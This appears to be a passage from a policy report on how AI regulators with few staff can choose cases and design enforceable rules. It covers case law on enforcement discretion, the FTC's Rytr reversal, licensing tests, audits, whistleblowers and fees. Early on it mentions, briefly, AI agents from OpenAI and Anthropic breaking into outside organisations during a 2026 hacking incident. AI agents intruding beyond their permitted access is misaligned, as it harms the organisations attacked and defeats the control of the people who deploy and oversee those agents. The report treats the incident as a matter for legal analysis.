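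The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from the training-data summary. The AI Office's checks on these models are most useful before or soon after release, while few people have a copy and the developer still has something to lose. Later, the AI Office can still act against European companies that offer the model as a service, but it is much less likely to reach a startup that runs its own copy, which even the publisher may not know exists.

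## When selective enforcement becomes unequal treatment

Regulators cannot pursue every startup that runs its own copy of a model, so the developers they do pursue can nearly always point to others that were left alone. OpenAI made this complaint when California sued it over the attack on Hugging Face. But the law in the United States and the European Union gives enforcers wide freedom to choose their cases.

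### Refusing to act

In the leading American case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row sued the Food and Drug Administration after it refused to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection that it had approved only as medicines. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that courts should presume they cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether its staff could do more good elsewhere, and that it knows more about these things than a judge. The Court also reasoned that an agency does not coerce anyone when it declines to act.

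Congress can take this freedom away. The Court had earlier let a union member challenge the Secretary of Labor's refusal to sue over a union election, because the statute required the secretary to investigate complaints and to sue if there was probable cause. The FDA's statute, by contrast, only authorised it to act. The justices left open whether courts could review a policy so extreme that an agency abandons its duties. Justice Brennan added that courts might review a refusal made in return for a bribe. Justice Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but rejected the presumption against review. He wanted courts to review refusals to enforce and to defer to the agency when it had a valid reason, such as limited resources.

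According to *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), a Notre Dame Law Review article, it is still unclear whether judges stay out of enforcement decisions because those decisions belong absolutely to the executive or because judges are badly placed to make them. If the second reason is right, a court might step in when an agency announces that it will never enforce a rule, since judging that policy would not require the court to rank the agency's cases. *Heckler* interprets a federal statute, so it does not bind state courts that review decisions by the attorneys general of Colorado or California, though state prosecutors generally have similar freedom.

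The EU gives complainants more protection. A customer of a German savings bank learned by accident that an employee had looked at his data several times without permission. The bank had reported this to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, and the employee had assured the bank in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on, but the bank had not told the customer. The authority took no action against the bank. According to the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), the customer argued that an authority that finds a violation must take some measure, though it may choose which one.

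The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-768/21* (2024) that an authority may refrain from acting where the organisation has already taken the necessary measures on its own initiative. But the GDPR requires the authority to handle each complaint and tell the complainant the outcome, which the complainant can challenge. According to datenschutz notizen's *Fines remain discretionary*, a court can then check whether the authority used its discretion properly, and an authority that did not consider the matter at all has broken the law. The bank's customer could therefore get a court to examine the authority's reasons, unlike the American prisoners.

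### The defence of being singled out

A firm that a regulator does pursue may complain that similar firms were spared, but this is hard to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black men charged with selling crack cocaine suspected that federal prosecutors had spared people of other races. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that defendants cannot see the prosecutors' files on such a claim until they produce credible evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races and did not. To win, they must then prove discriminatory effect and purpose. Most evidence of purpose is in the files, so few defendants get that far.

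According to Reed Smith's *The vindictive prosecution defense*, selective enforcement becomes unequal treatment only when the difference in treatment is deliberate, "not simply a product of lax enforcement", and rests on an improper ground such as race, religion or the exercise of free speech. A regulator that spares other violators because it is short of staff does not meet these conditions.

OpenAI could argue that California has not sued Anthropic, a similar company whose model entered three outside organisations the same summer. The state could answer that the attack by OpenAI's agents was larger and that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation, an accusation reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If the accusation is true, the state had a legitimate reason to choose OpenAI, because sparing a company that withholds evidence would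 encourage others to withhold it too.

OpenAI would also have to show an improper motive, such as wanting to punish it for criticising the state. Wanting to make an example of a well-known company would not be enough. No evidence of an improper motive has come to light. When the attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, his office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Nobody outside the office can tell how closely it is monitoring those other companies.

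The complaint would probably do no better in the EU. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a company that had broken competition law could not escape a penalty just because the Commission had not fined another trader. If the AI Office fined OpenAI but not Anthropic over the summer's incidents, OpenAI would have to argue that it had not broken the law or that the fine was too high.

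### Pursuing the worst offenders on purpose

Some scholars think regulators should be openly selective. *Strategic Enforcement* (Lemos and Stein, 2010) compares three ways to enforce a rule. An enforcer can pursue every violation it learns of, but it usually lacks the resources. It can punish a few violators harshly to make up for the many it misses, but this tempts it to choose easy cases. Or it can pursue only the worst violators at any given time and tolerate the rest.

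In their example, the fine is $5,000 for an average violation and $10,000 for one of the worst. The table compares an enforcer that catches half of all violators with one that catches 90% of the worst and ignores everyone else.

| Policy | Expected fine, average violation | Expected fine, worst violation | Cost of moving from average to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch half of all violators | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
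| Catch 90% of the worst only | $0 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

A violator that could gain $8,000 by moving from an average violation to one of the worst would do so under the first policy but not the second. As some violators improve, those who don't become more conspicuous and have to improve too. The process can stop well short of full compliance, when violators reach a level at which they all feel safe.

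Selective enforcement works best when violators cannot see what others do or coordinate with them. Lemos and Stein cite the American tax authority, which gives each return a secret score based on how far its income and deductions differ from the norm. Taxpayers know that a high score can lead to an audit, but they do not know the formula or the cut-off, so each has a reason to claim less than others might.

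AI developers' safety frameworks fit this model badly. A dozen companies can read one another's documents and settle on the same mediocre standard, and several already omit the same safeguards. Confidential incident reports fit it better, because the regulator would see every company's reports while each company would see only its own. But a developer could then avoid looking like the worst by reporting less, so the regulator would need another way to check whether the reports were complete.

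Lemos and Stein also explain why private enforcers tend to choose the wrong targets. Suppose a music company can afford one lawsuit. A pirate business has sold copies of 20 albums and disappeared, and a single mother has downloaded five. The company has a 5% chance of finding the business and winning $3 million, at a cost of $50,000, so it would gain $100,000 on average. Suing the mother costs $5,000 and could take $125,000 of the value of her house, a gain of $120,000, so the company sues her. Lemos and Stein propose that courts award high statutory damages only against the worst infringers and limit everyone else's liability to the owner's actual loss.

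A regulator might also choose the best-known violator instead of the worst, because more firms will hear about the case and more people use its products. OpenAI may be both the best-known and the worst. But targeting the best-known violator does not push developers to compete to improve, as targeting the worst does, because a famous developer cannot become less famous by complying and an obscure one with worse practices need not fear enforcement.

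### Notice, critics and settlements

Secret cut-offs raise a problem of fair notice. A driver who goes 70 in a 55 zone knows it is illegal, even without knowing the speed at which police usually stop people. A developer that must take "reasonable" care has no such limit to follow. Lemos and Stein see an advantage in letting an enforcer compare firms without defining the standard. But the firm then learns the standard only after a penalty, and that standard depends on what its competitors did. A developer with a new kind of product may stand out just because nobody else makes one.

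Discretion can also put pressure on people who criticise the government. According to Techdirt, a site strongly critical of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, a month after a federal court found that its investigation of the group violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The case did not involve AI, but the FTC has the same discretion over AI developers. A company that sees critics investigated may stay quiet about AI policy, and this is hard to measure because nobody records what companies decide not to say.

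Settlements create a further problem because a firm may accept an agency's reading of the law that no judge has tested. Small firms are especially likely to settle, since a trial can cost more than the business is worth. Other firms then treat the settlement as a guide to the law.

### The FTC's reversal on Rytr

The FTC's case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, shows how unreliable such a guide can be. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* recounts that in September 2024 the agency announced cases against five companies under the name "Operation AI Comply". Three concerned old-fashioned business-opportunity schemes sold with claims about AI. The case against Rytr instead concerned a feature that wrote customer reviews, which the FTC argued gave users the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews.

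On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which had lasted 53 weeks instead of the usual 20 years. The FTC wrote in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had never described a violation. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception or that anyone had published a false review. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit.

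The decision looks principled in some respects. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented from the case in 2024, arguing that its logic would condemn the makers of pencils and printers too. The agency also said it would continue enforcement like its order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". This gives other firms a usable distinction between a company that deceives its own customers and one whose customers might deceive somebody else.

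The FTC reopened the case because of AI policy as well as legal doubts. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to review all its orders and, where appropriate, change those that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* reports that Rytr's was the first order it acted on. An order with the same legal mistake against a company that does not use AI would not have met that test. The decision was also one-sided. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that only two of the five commission seats were filled, both by Republicans. Rytr did not object, and under *Heckler* and the rules on who may sue, a competitor or misled shopper would have had little chance in court.

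The reversal makes other settlements less credible. A company under an FTC order now has a reason to ask for the same treatment, and one still negotiating a settlement may prefer to wait for the next administration.

The FTC has also withdrawn a policy that required health apps to warn users about data breaches, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. The withdrawal loosens requirements for every health app, so it does not favour one company over another.

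### Federal pressure on state laws

Federal officials can also be selective about which state laws they attack. On 11 December 2025 the White House issued an executive order on national AI policy, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name because that law might require companies to prevent discrimination they did not intend. The order did not mention Texas's AI law, which also covered discrimination.

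An administration that objects to liability for unintended effects would have a consistent reason to treat Texas's law differently from Colorado's, because the Texas law prohibits only intentional discrimination. The different treatment could also be political, since Texas has a Republican government and Colorado a Democratic one. A fairer test would be how the administration treats a state with a Republican government and a law like Colorado's.

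Whatever the motive, a threat to sue a state over its AI law weakens enforcement against all the developers the law covers. A developer that expects the law to be struck down or repealed may put off spending on compliance. Colorado has since replaced its law with a narrower one, which the FTC still considered insufficient, according to Arnold & Porter.

### Campaigns in China

Chinese regulators often alternate between long periods of leniency and short, intense crackdowns, a pattern known as campaign-style enforcement. China's antimonopoly law took effect in 2008. From 2015, the online retailer Alibaba pressed merchants not to sell on rival platforms. The market regulator opened an investigation only in December 2020, two months after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. It fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, the following April. Within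 days, officials summoned 34 other internet companies and gave them a month to correct their own violations.

The Alibaba case took less than four months, while the Google Android case took more than 13 years. Companies that the regulator had not investigated also took notice. But the timing suggests that Jack Ma's speech influenced the case. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because Alibaba was also China's largest online retailer and a natural first target.

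The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that the pattern comes from how power is organised. Agencies tolerate violations while the leadership favours growth, then compete to show zeal once leaders signal displeasure. A company in that position learns more from leaders' speeches than from the text of the law.

AI regulation has partly followed this pattern. Since August 2023, China has required companies to register many public generative AI services. In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a three-month campaign against misuse of AI, including unregistered services. By June, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing 960,000 pieces of content. This sudden shift to enforcement suggests that limited capacity was not the only reason the regulator had left these services alone. The figures do not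 show how many services stayed registered or careful after the campaign.

### Telling a priority from favouritism

A regulator can bring the same cases whether it is following its priorities or favouring certain firms. Measures such as published criteria, written reasons and outside review are remedies for both bad priorities and favouritism. They also help outsiders tell the two apart, provided that the regulator published its criteria before it knew which firms they would affect.

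| Decision | Criteria published beforehand | Reasons for leaving a firm alone | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse spares the savings bank | Yes, the factors listed in the GDPR | Yes, in a decision sent to the customer | Yes, by a court |
| The FTC cancels Rytr's order | Yes, but they favoured AI companies | Yes, in a six-page order | Unlikely, since nobody was in a position to sue |
| California sues OpenAI | None apparent | None apparent for other developers | Of the case, but hardly of the choice |
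| China fines Alibaba | The law, but no stated order of priority | None for the earlier years | Very limited |

A regulator can publish its enforcement criteria and still be partial, because the criteria themselves can favour somebody, as the Rytr case shows. Reasons for individual decisions are easier to check against one another. If the FTC kept an order against one AI company and cancelled a similar order against another, readers could see whether the two explanations were consistent.

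Courts cannot always correct an enforcement decision that they find suspect. In February 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop its corruption case against New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, and members of Congress asked whether it had done so in return for his help with immigration enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prosecutorial Discretion* (2025). The judge wrote that the arrangement "smacks of a bargain", but he dismissed the case because he could not force the government to prosecute.

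EU competition law goes further but still leaves the regulator discretion. In its 1992 *Automec* judgment, the EU's General Court accepted that the Commission may reject a complaint because other cases matter more to the Union. But the Commission must explain the rejection, and the complainant can ask a court to check the explanation.

Giving reasons takes staff time. If the Colorado attorney general's office spent two hours explaining the outcome of each of the 26,993 consumer complaints it received in 2025, it would need about 30 more full-time employees. Explaining only the investigations it opened and closed without action would take at most 230 hours a year. Those explanations would not reveal favouritism in choosing which complaints to investigate, but an outside auditor could look for it in a random sample of the complaints that were not investigated. The New York State Comptroller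 did a similar review of New York City's enforcement of its hiring law, and the Comptroller's auditors could examine records that a defendant seeking evidence under *Armstrong* would probably never see.

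## Designing AI rules that few inspectors can enforce

Written reasons and outside review can make a regulator's choice of cases fairer, but they do not help it bring more cases. Legislators can instead write rules that need fewer inspections. A rule can, for example, make violations easy to see from outside, require developers to prove that they comply, or give auditors, employees, injured people and the press a part in enforcement.

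### Duties that anyone can check

If a law requires companies to publish a document by a certain date, a regulator can check compliance without visiting them. At five minutes per website, one person could check 1,000 companies in about two weeks. Because detection is almost certain, the fine needs to be only slightly larger than what a company saves by not writing the document to deter violations.

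Making violations visible helps only if the regulator acts on them. Anyone can see that a cookie banner has no reject button, yet most banners in the European sample still lacked one six years after the GDPR took effect. When a regulator ignores a public violation, other companies can see that too. A law whose violations are easy to see can therefore lose credibility faster than one whose violations are hidden.

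The regulator also needs to know which companies a rule covers, and New York City does not know this for its hiring law. New York State will have a list of large frontier developers because its RAISE Act requires them to register and to renew every two years, as Kwon and Casper explain. The EU will need similar lists for its fundamental-rights assessments of high-risk AI systems. Organisations must complete these on an official template and send the results to a national authority, according to Uuk. The Commission plans to turn the template into an automated tool, which would make blank answers easy to find. But the authority will notice that an organisation has filed nothing only if it already knows that the organisation uses such a system.

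Checking that a document exists is much easier than judging its quality. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) criticises the EU AI Act on this point. A regulator can verify that a company ran tests, completed its documentation and reported incidents without judging how well it did any of them. How much these steps improve safety depends on how well legislators predicted which steps would matter. A procedure that suits credit scoring may be useless for moderating online content. Microsoft, which the Act regulates, funded the research, though the paper also argues that regulators should pay more attention to the companies that supply AI.

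The alternative is an outcome rule, which specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. Outcome rules remove some excuses. For example, the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument.

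In practice, guidance can soften an outcome rule. Suppose a law forbids chatbots to ever give children instructions for self-harm. Companies ask how to comply, and the regulator recommends age checks, a content filter and monthly tests. If a company does all three and its chatbot still fails once, the regulator will struggle to justify a heavy fine. Reed and colleagues point out that enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance need only fix the problem for the future. The duty becomes one of "due diligence", stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. Inspectors then check whether the company took the three recommended steps, so the outcome rule becomes a list of procedures again.

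Guidance is still worth publishing, because small firms often break rules they do not understand. A regulator can limit how much guidance weakens enforcement by saying that following it reduces the fine but does not remove it.

Legislators face a similar choice when they decide which AI systems a law covers. For models that a company uses only internally, Kwon and Casper compare functional and mechanical criteria. Functional criteria are based on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Mechanical criteria are based on a number, such as the total computing power used to run the system. Functional criteria are tied more directly to the real risk, but a regulator has to rely on the company's own description. Mechanical criteria are easier to verify and harder to game, but they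 may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

A regulator with few staff could use both a mechanical limit and companies' answers about what each system does. The limit would determine which systems a company must report, and the answers would help the regulator choose which to inspect. Some inspections would have to be random, to catch companies that describe a risky system as harmless. The numbers used to apply the limit also need checking, as the organisations that wrote to EU leaders in November argued.

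### Making developers prove that they comply

Usually a regulator has to prove that a company broke a rule, so a company that nobody investigates can keep breaking it. A law can instead require developers to show that a product complies before they sell it. The developer then produces the evidence at its own expense, and the regulator no longer has to find every violator.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when rules can deter violators without inspections. In its model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which caps the price the provider may charge according to how its AI model performs on tests. The regulator designs the licences so that providers that break the rules cannot expect to earn back the fee, while every compliant provider can find a licence it expects to be profitable. If providers are rational, those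 that would break the rules do not enter the market.

The simplest version is a test that a model passes or fails. Suppose the right to sell a product is worth €10 million, the fee is €500,000 and the test wrongly passes 5% of bad models. A developer with a bad model can expect to gain €500,000 by trying, which equals the fee, so it has no reason to apply. To deter such developers, the rate of wrong passes must not exceed the fee divided by the value of the right to sell. The developer must also pay for each attempt. If it paid only once, it could submit 20 bad models and have a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

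A test can also be too strict. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, the fee was 15% of the market's value. When the test made wrong passes very rare, compliant providers had less than a 15% chance of passing, so nobody had a reason to apply. More test data can reduce both wrong passes and wrong failures, but it costs money.

The paper's main result concerns providers that combine several models. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse at least 75% of test requests for help with biological weapons and at least 75% of those for help with hacking.

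| System | Refuses weapons requests | Refuses hacking requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 60% | Fails |
| Model B | 60% | 100% | Fails |
| A or B, chosen at random for each request | 80% | 80% | Passes |

A provider can sometimes pass a test by switching randomly between two models that each violate the rules. This improves neither model, and a user whose request is refused can ask again until the weaker one answers. Singh and colleagues proved that a regulator that sees only test results can separate all violators from all compliant providers only if every random mixture of violating models also counts as a violation. (Mathematically, the set of violating test distributions must be closed and convex.) AI rules are often checklists of several minimum scores, which usually fail this condition.

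Regulators can reject every result that a mixture could produce, but this also excludes an honest provider whose single model refuses 80% of both kinds of request. Or they can replace the separate minimums with a required average refusal rate of, say, 85%. Models A and B and the mixture would all fail, but a model that refuses every weapons request and only 70% of hacking requests would pass. If inspectors can look inside the service, they can avoid the problem by testing each model separately.

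Singh and colleagues also tried the licences on two image models that had to tell land birds from water birds. The first model relied on the background of the photograph, which the rule prohibited, and the second relied on it much less. After 300 test images, the second model's licence had grown to the maximum of 250 units, while the first model's licence never covered the fee of 15. This was an easy test because the researchers knew in advance what the violation looked like, which a regulator often won't know about a new AI system. In another simulation, the method also deterred a compliant provider, which stayed out of the market although its fairness gap was 0.5 and the limit was 0.6.

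The paper ends by warning that shifting the burden of proof may raise the cost of entering the market and strengthen large companies. Producing the evidence, like other fixed costs of compliance, takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. The fee is also hard to set. A 5% chance of wrongly passing is worth €100 million to a company whose product could earn €2 billion, so a €500,000 fee would not deter it from trying. A €100 million fee would, but it would exclude every small developer. A fee proportional to expected sales would treat large and small developers more equally.

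The EU AI Act uses part of this idea for high-risk systems, whose developers will have to complete a conformity procedure before sale. But Reed and colleagues note that the Act presumes a developer complies if it follows official EU standards, which shifts some of the burden back to the regulator. Requiring proof before sale also doesn't cover models that a company only uses internally. For products on sale, inspectors still have to look for unlicensed sellers, though that is easier than judging whether a model is safe.

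### Outside auditors

Independent auditors can check far more companies than a regulator's own staff can. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that reports bad news.

The Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers also tested random pollution inspections, had this problem. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. If a plant filed no audit, the state could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

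Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than the measurements usually cost. According to auditors and plants, some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Auditors apparently did not take all the readings they reported, and the regulator did not trust the reports and hardly used them.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors and changed the system for a randomly chosen half:

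- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the change came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. The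 regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants faced the most severe consequences if auditors reported honestly.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most, though evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results, which come from one industry in one state, may not apply elsewhere. The experiment is still the best evidence available on how to keep auditors honest, because the researchers measured both the false reports and the pollution.

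Re-checks save a regulator a great deal of work because it could supervise the auditors instead of every plant. If an auditor falsified its reports on 15 plants and the regulator had a 20% chance of re-checking each plant, it would have a 96% chance of re-checking at least one of the 15. If the auditor falsified only one report, the chance of re-checking that plant would be 20%.

The audits planned for AI developers have few of these protections. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards exist. These commitments are voluntary, but Illinois will require audits by law from 2028, which gives the state time to decide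 who picks the auditors and who re-checks their work. If developers may choose their auditors freely, the results will probably resemble those of Gujarat's old system.

Some AI companies already let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access like that of employees, and compared them to bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with four organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators can see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. But unlike banks, which cannot send their examiners away, these companies grant access by agreement and could decline to renew it. If the law gave regulators the complete reports, companies could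 redact trade secrets from the published versions without hiding problems from the people who can act on them.

In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic (2026) suggest a more ambitious approach, in which governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The private regulators would develop ways to achieve those outcomes, monitor their clients and, with government authorisation, fine them. The government would then oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. If it could do ten full inspections a year, it could inspect each of ten private regulators annually, but each of 1,000 companies only once a century.

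Companies could still choose their regulator, a freedom that the Gujarat experiment took away. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. They admit that this depends on a government willing to pay for oversight. Credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight and were legally shielded from liability for errors, failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, America's aviation authority relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise the company.

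The proposal also requires each private regulator to have enough clients that it can afford to lose one. If three regulators shared a dozen frontier developers, each would have four, and losing one would cost it about a quarter of its income, so it would be reluctant to report a client. The model fits hiring software better, since thousands of employers use it and losing one would cost a regulator little.

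For the most capable models, a government could copy the Gujarat experiment more closely. It could charge developers a fee, assign them evaluators from an approved list and pay another team to repeat some of the tests. Few organisations have the skills to test these models, and many of those already work with the developers, so conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid. Models also change faster than factories. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to new tools, and each change may look minor. The developer would have to keep a copy of the version the first evaluator tested so that the second team could check the results.

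### Incident reports, whistleblowers and lawsuits

Incident reporting relies on companies for information. California and New York shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Kwon and Casper warn that incident reports describe failures but not the normal operations that led to them. The quarterly summaries include the company's conclusions but not the test data, so officials cannot verify them.

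Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues explain that a company with little monitoring can plausibly say it did not know about a problem, while a company that monitors thoroughly produces evidence against itself. Suppose a developer has ten incidents a year. With good monitoring, it notices and reports nine of them, and each report costs it €1 million in penalties. Outsiders discover 10% of the incidents it does not report, and each discovery costs it €3 million.

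| Developer's choice | Yearly cost if reported incidents bring penalties | Yearly cost if prompt reports bring none |
|---|---|---|
| Good monitoring | €9.3 million | €0.3 million |
| No monitoring | €3 million | €3 million |

A developer that wants to save money will monitor its models only if it is not penalised for incidents it reports promptly. American pilots have long had similar protection. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports to NASA within ten days. Protection for AI developers should not cover deliberate violations, and developers should still have to compensate people injured in an incident. The law could also fine developers for failing to monitor.

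Employees can report what a company hides. Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source of information about models that a company uses internally. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer outside the safety team may not have the same protection. The law also requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the investigation. When Kwon and Casper analysed New York's act in January 2026, they found no whistleblower provisions in it.

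Whistleblowing is a stronger threat to large companies than to small ones. If 50 employees know that their company skipped a safety test and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only five know, it is 10%. A company can also lower the risk of a report by telling fewer people.

Rewards make reporting more likely, just as leniency programmes give cartel members a reason to confess. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a similar share would be at most $300,000, which may not make up for losing a well-paid career in AI research. Rewards can also attract more reports than an office can read. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than half from two people.

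Private lawsuits need no public staff apart from the courts. They work best when victims know they have been harmed and the law sets a minimum payment, as the Anthropic copyright settlement showed. But a minimum payment can produce claims out of proportion to the harm.

Illinois has had this problem with its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. People can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan counts as a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose workers scanned their fingerprints to see their pay records, estimated that it could owe up to 9,500 people more than $17 billion. In 2024 legislators limited each person to one payment, which would cap White Castle's liability at about $9.5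 million at the $1,000 rate.

Companies facing such sums may settle weak claims, and small ones may stop offering a harmless product. Lawyers also have little reason to sue a firm without money, though Clearview AI, which could not afford a large payment, settled an American privacy case by giving the people whose photos it had collected a 23% stake in the company. If a developer breaks its own safety framework but no accident follows, nobody has an injury to sue over.

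In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the AI law. The state could let people sue over the violations that are easiest to prove, such as failing to send a notice after an adverse decision, and limit each person to one modest payment. It could leave harder questions, such as whether a human really reconsidered an application, to the attorney general. Employers would then face some risk without many speculative claims, though applicants would still have to find out that software played a part in the decision.

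### Publicity

A regulator can increase the effect of each finished case by publicising it. In 2009 America's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), with about 2,000 inspectors for the whole country, began issuing press releases about serious violators in most regions. It sent them to local newspapers and trade publications when a penalty exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

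In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) measured the effect using the penalty cut-off for press releases. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cut-off have probably behaved much alike, but only those above it get a press release. Johnson compared later violations at other workplaces near each group. Those near a publicised violator had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The effect reached about three miles. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

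Press releases multiply the effect of inspections but cannot replace them, because OSHA had to inspect a violator and set a penalty before it had anything to publicise.

Employers improved safety where unions were strong but not where they were weak, and local newspaper coverage made the press releases more effective. This is probably because bad publicity helped workers demand safer conditions. AI developers have few unionised employees, so others would have to apply the pressure. Business customers could do so, especially banks and hospitals that have their own regulators. Skilled researchers could too, because rival companies want to hire them.

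Publicity would probably do little further harm to the reputation of a company like OpenAI, whose failures already make headlines. It might do much more harm to a little-known company whose software screens job applicants for hundreds of employers. A startup with no customers has little reputation to lose, but it might learn from the regulator's press release what counts as a violation.

A fixed cut-off also prevents officials from choosing whom to embarrass. But it gives a company facing a $46,000 penalty a reason to negotiate a small reduction, so the regulator should base the decision on the original penalty or the type of violation.

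### Fees and public records

These designs need fewer staff, but most still need some, and legislators can cut a regulator's budget without changing the law. Funding the regulator through fees on the companies it oversees would help protect it. If a dozen frontier developers each paid €5 million a year, the €60 million would pay for 400 specialists at €150,000 each, about 11 times the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit. The fee would be 0.025% of revenue for a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue.

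Fees also have an advantage over letting a regulator keep its fines. A regulator funded by fines has a reason to pursue the richest companies and little reason to inspect firms that probably comply, while fees bring in the same amount whatever inspectors find.

The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, lets the Commission charge the largest platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for their own supervision. A platform that makes a loss therefore pays nothing. Many AI developers spend more than they earn, so they would pay nothing under a fee on profits, and revenue or computing power would be a better basis. In 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act.

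Companies that pay for a regulator may also gain influence over it. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and the agency has agreed to deadlines in return, such as reviewing 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months. The money has made reviews faster. But Congress has to renew the system every five years, and the industry negotiates the terms with the agency beforehand. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would depend even more on industry money, and the government would still need public funds to oversee them.

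A fee that rises with revenue can keep payments low for small developers. The law should let the regulator spend the money on inspecting companies that pay no fee, because otherwise a fee on a dozen large developers would fund more supervision of only those developers.

A regulator should also publish how it uses its staff, including the inspections that found nothing wrong, because publishing these can keep firms out of the capacity trap. If a regulator oversees 100 developers, inspects ten a year and fines two, developers can see that the inspection rate is 10% if it also publishes the eight clean results.

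Publishing inspection numbers can also weaken deterrence. If the regulator inspected only one of 100 developers in a year, the other 99 would learn from the published number that they were unlikely to be inspected. A weak regulator therefore has a reason to keep its record private, so the law should require publication. Legislators could then see the inspection rate fall and decide whether to fund more inspections, which would make it easier to believe a promise to keep inspecting.

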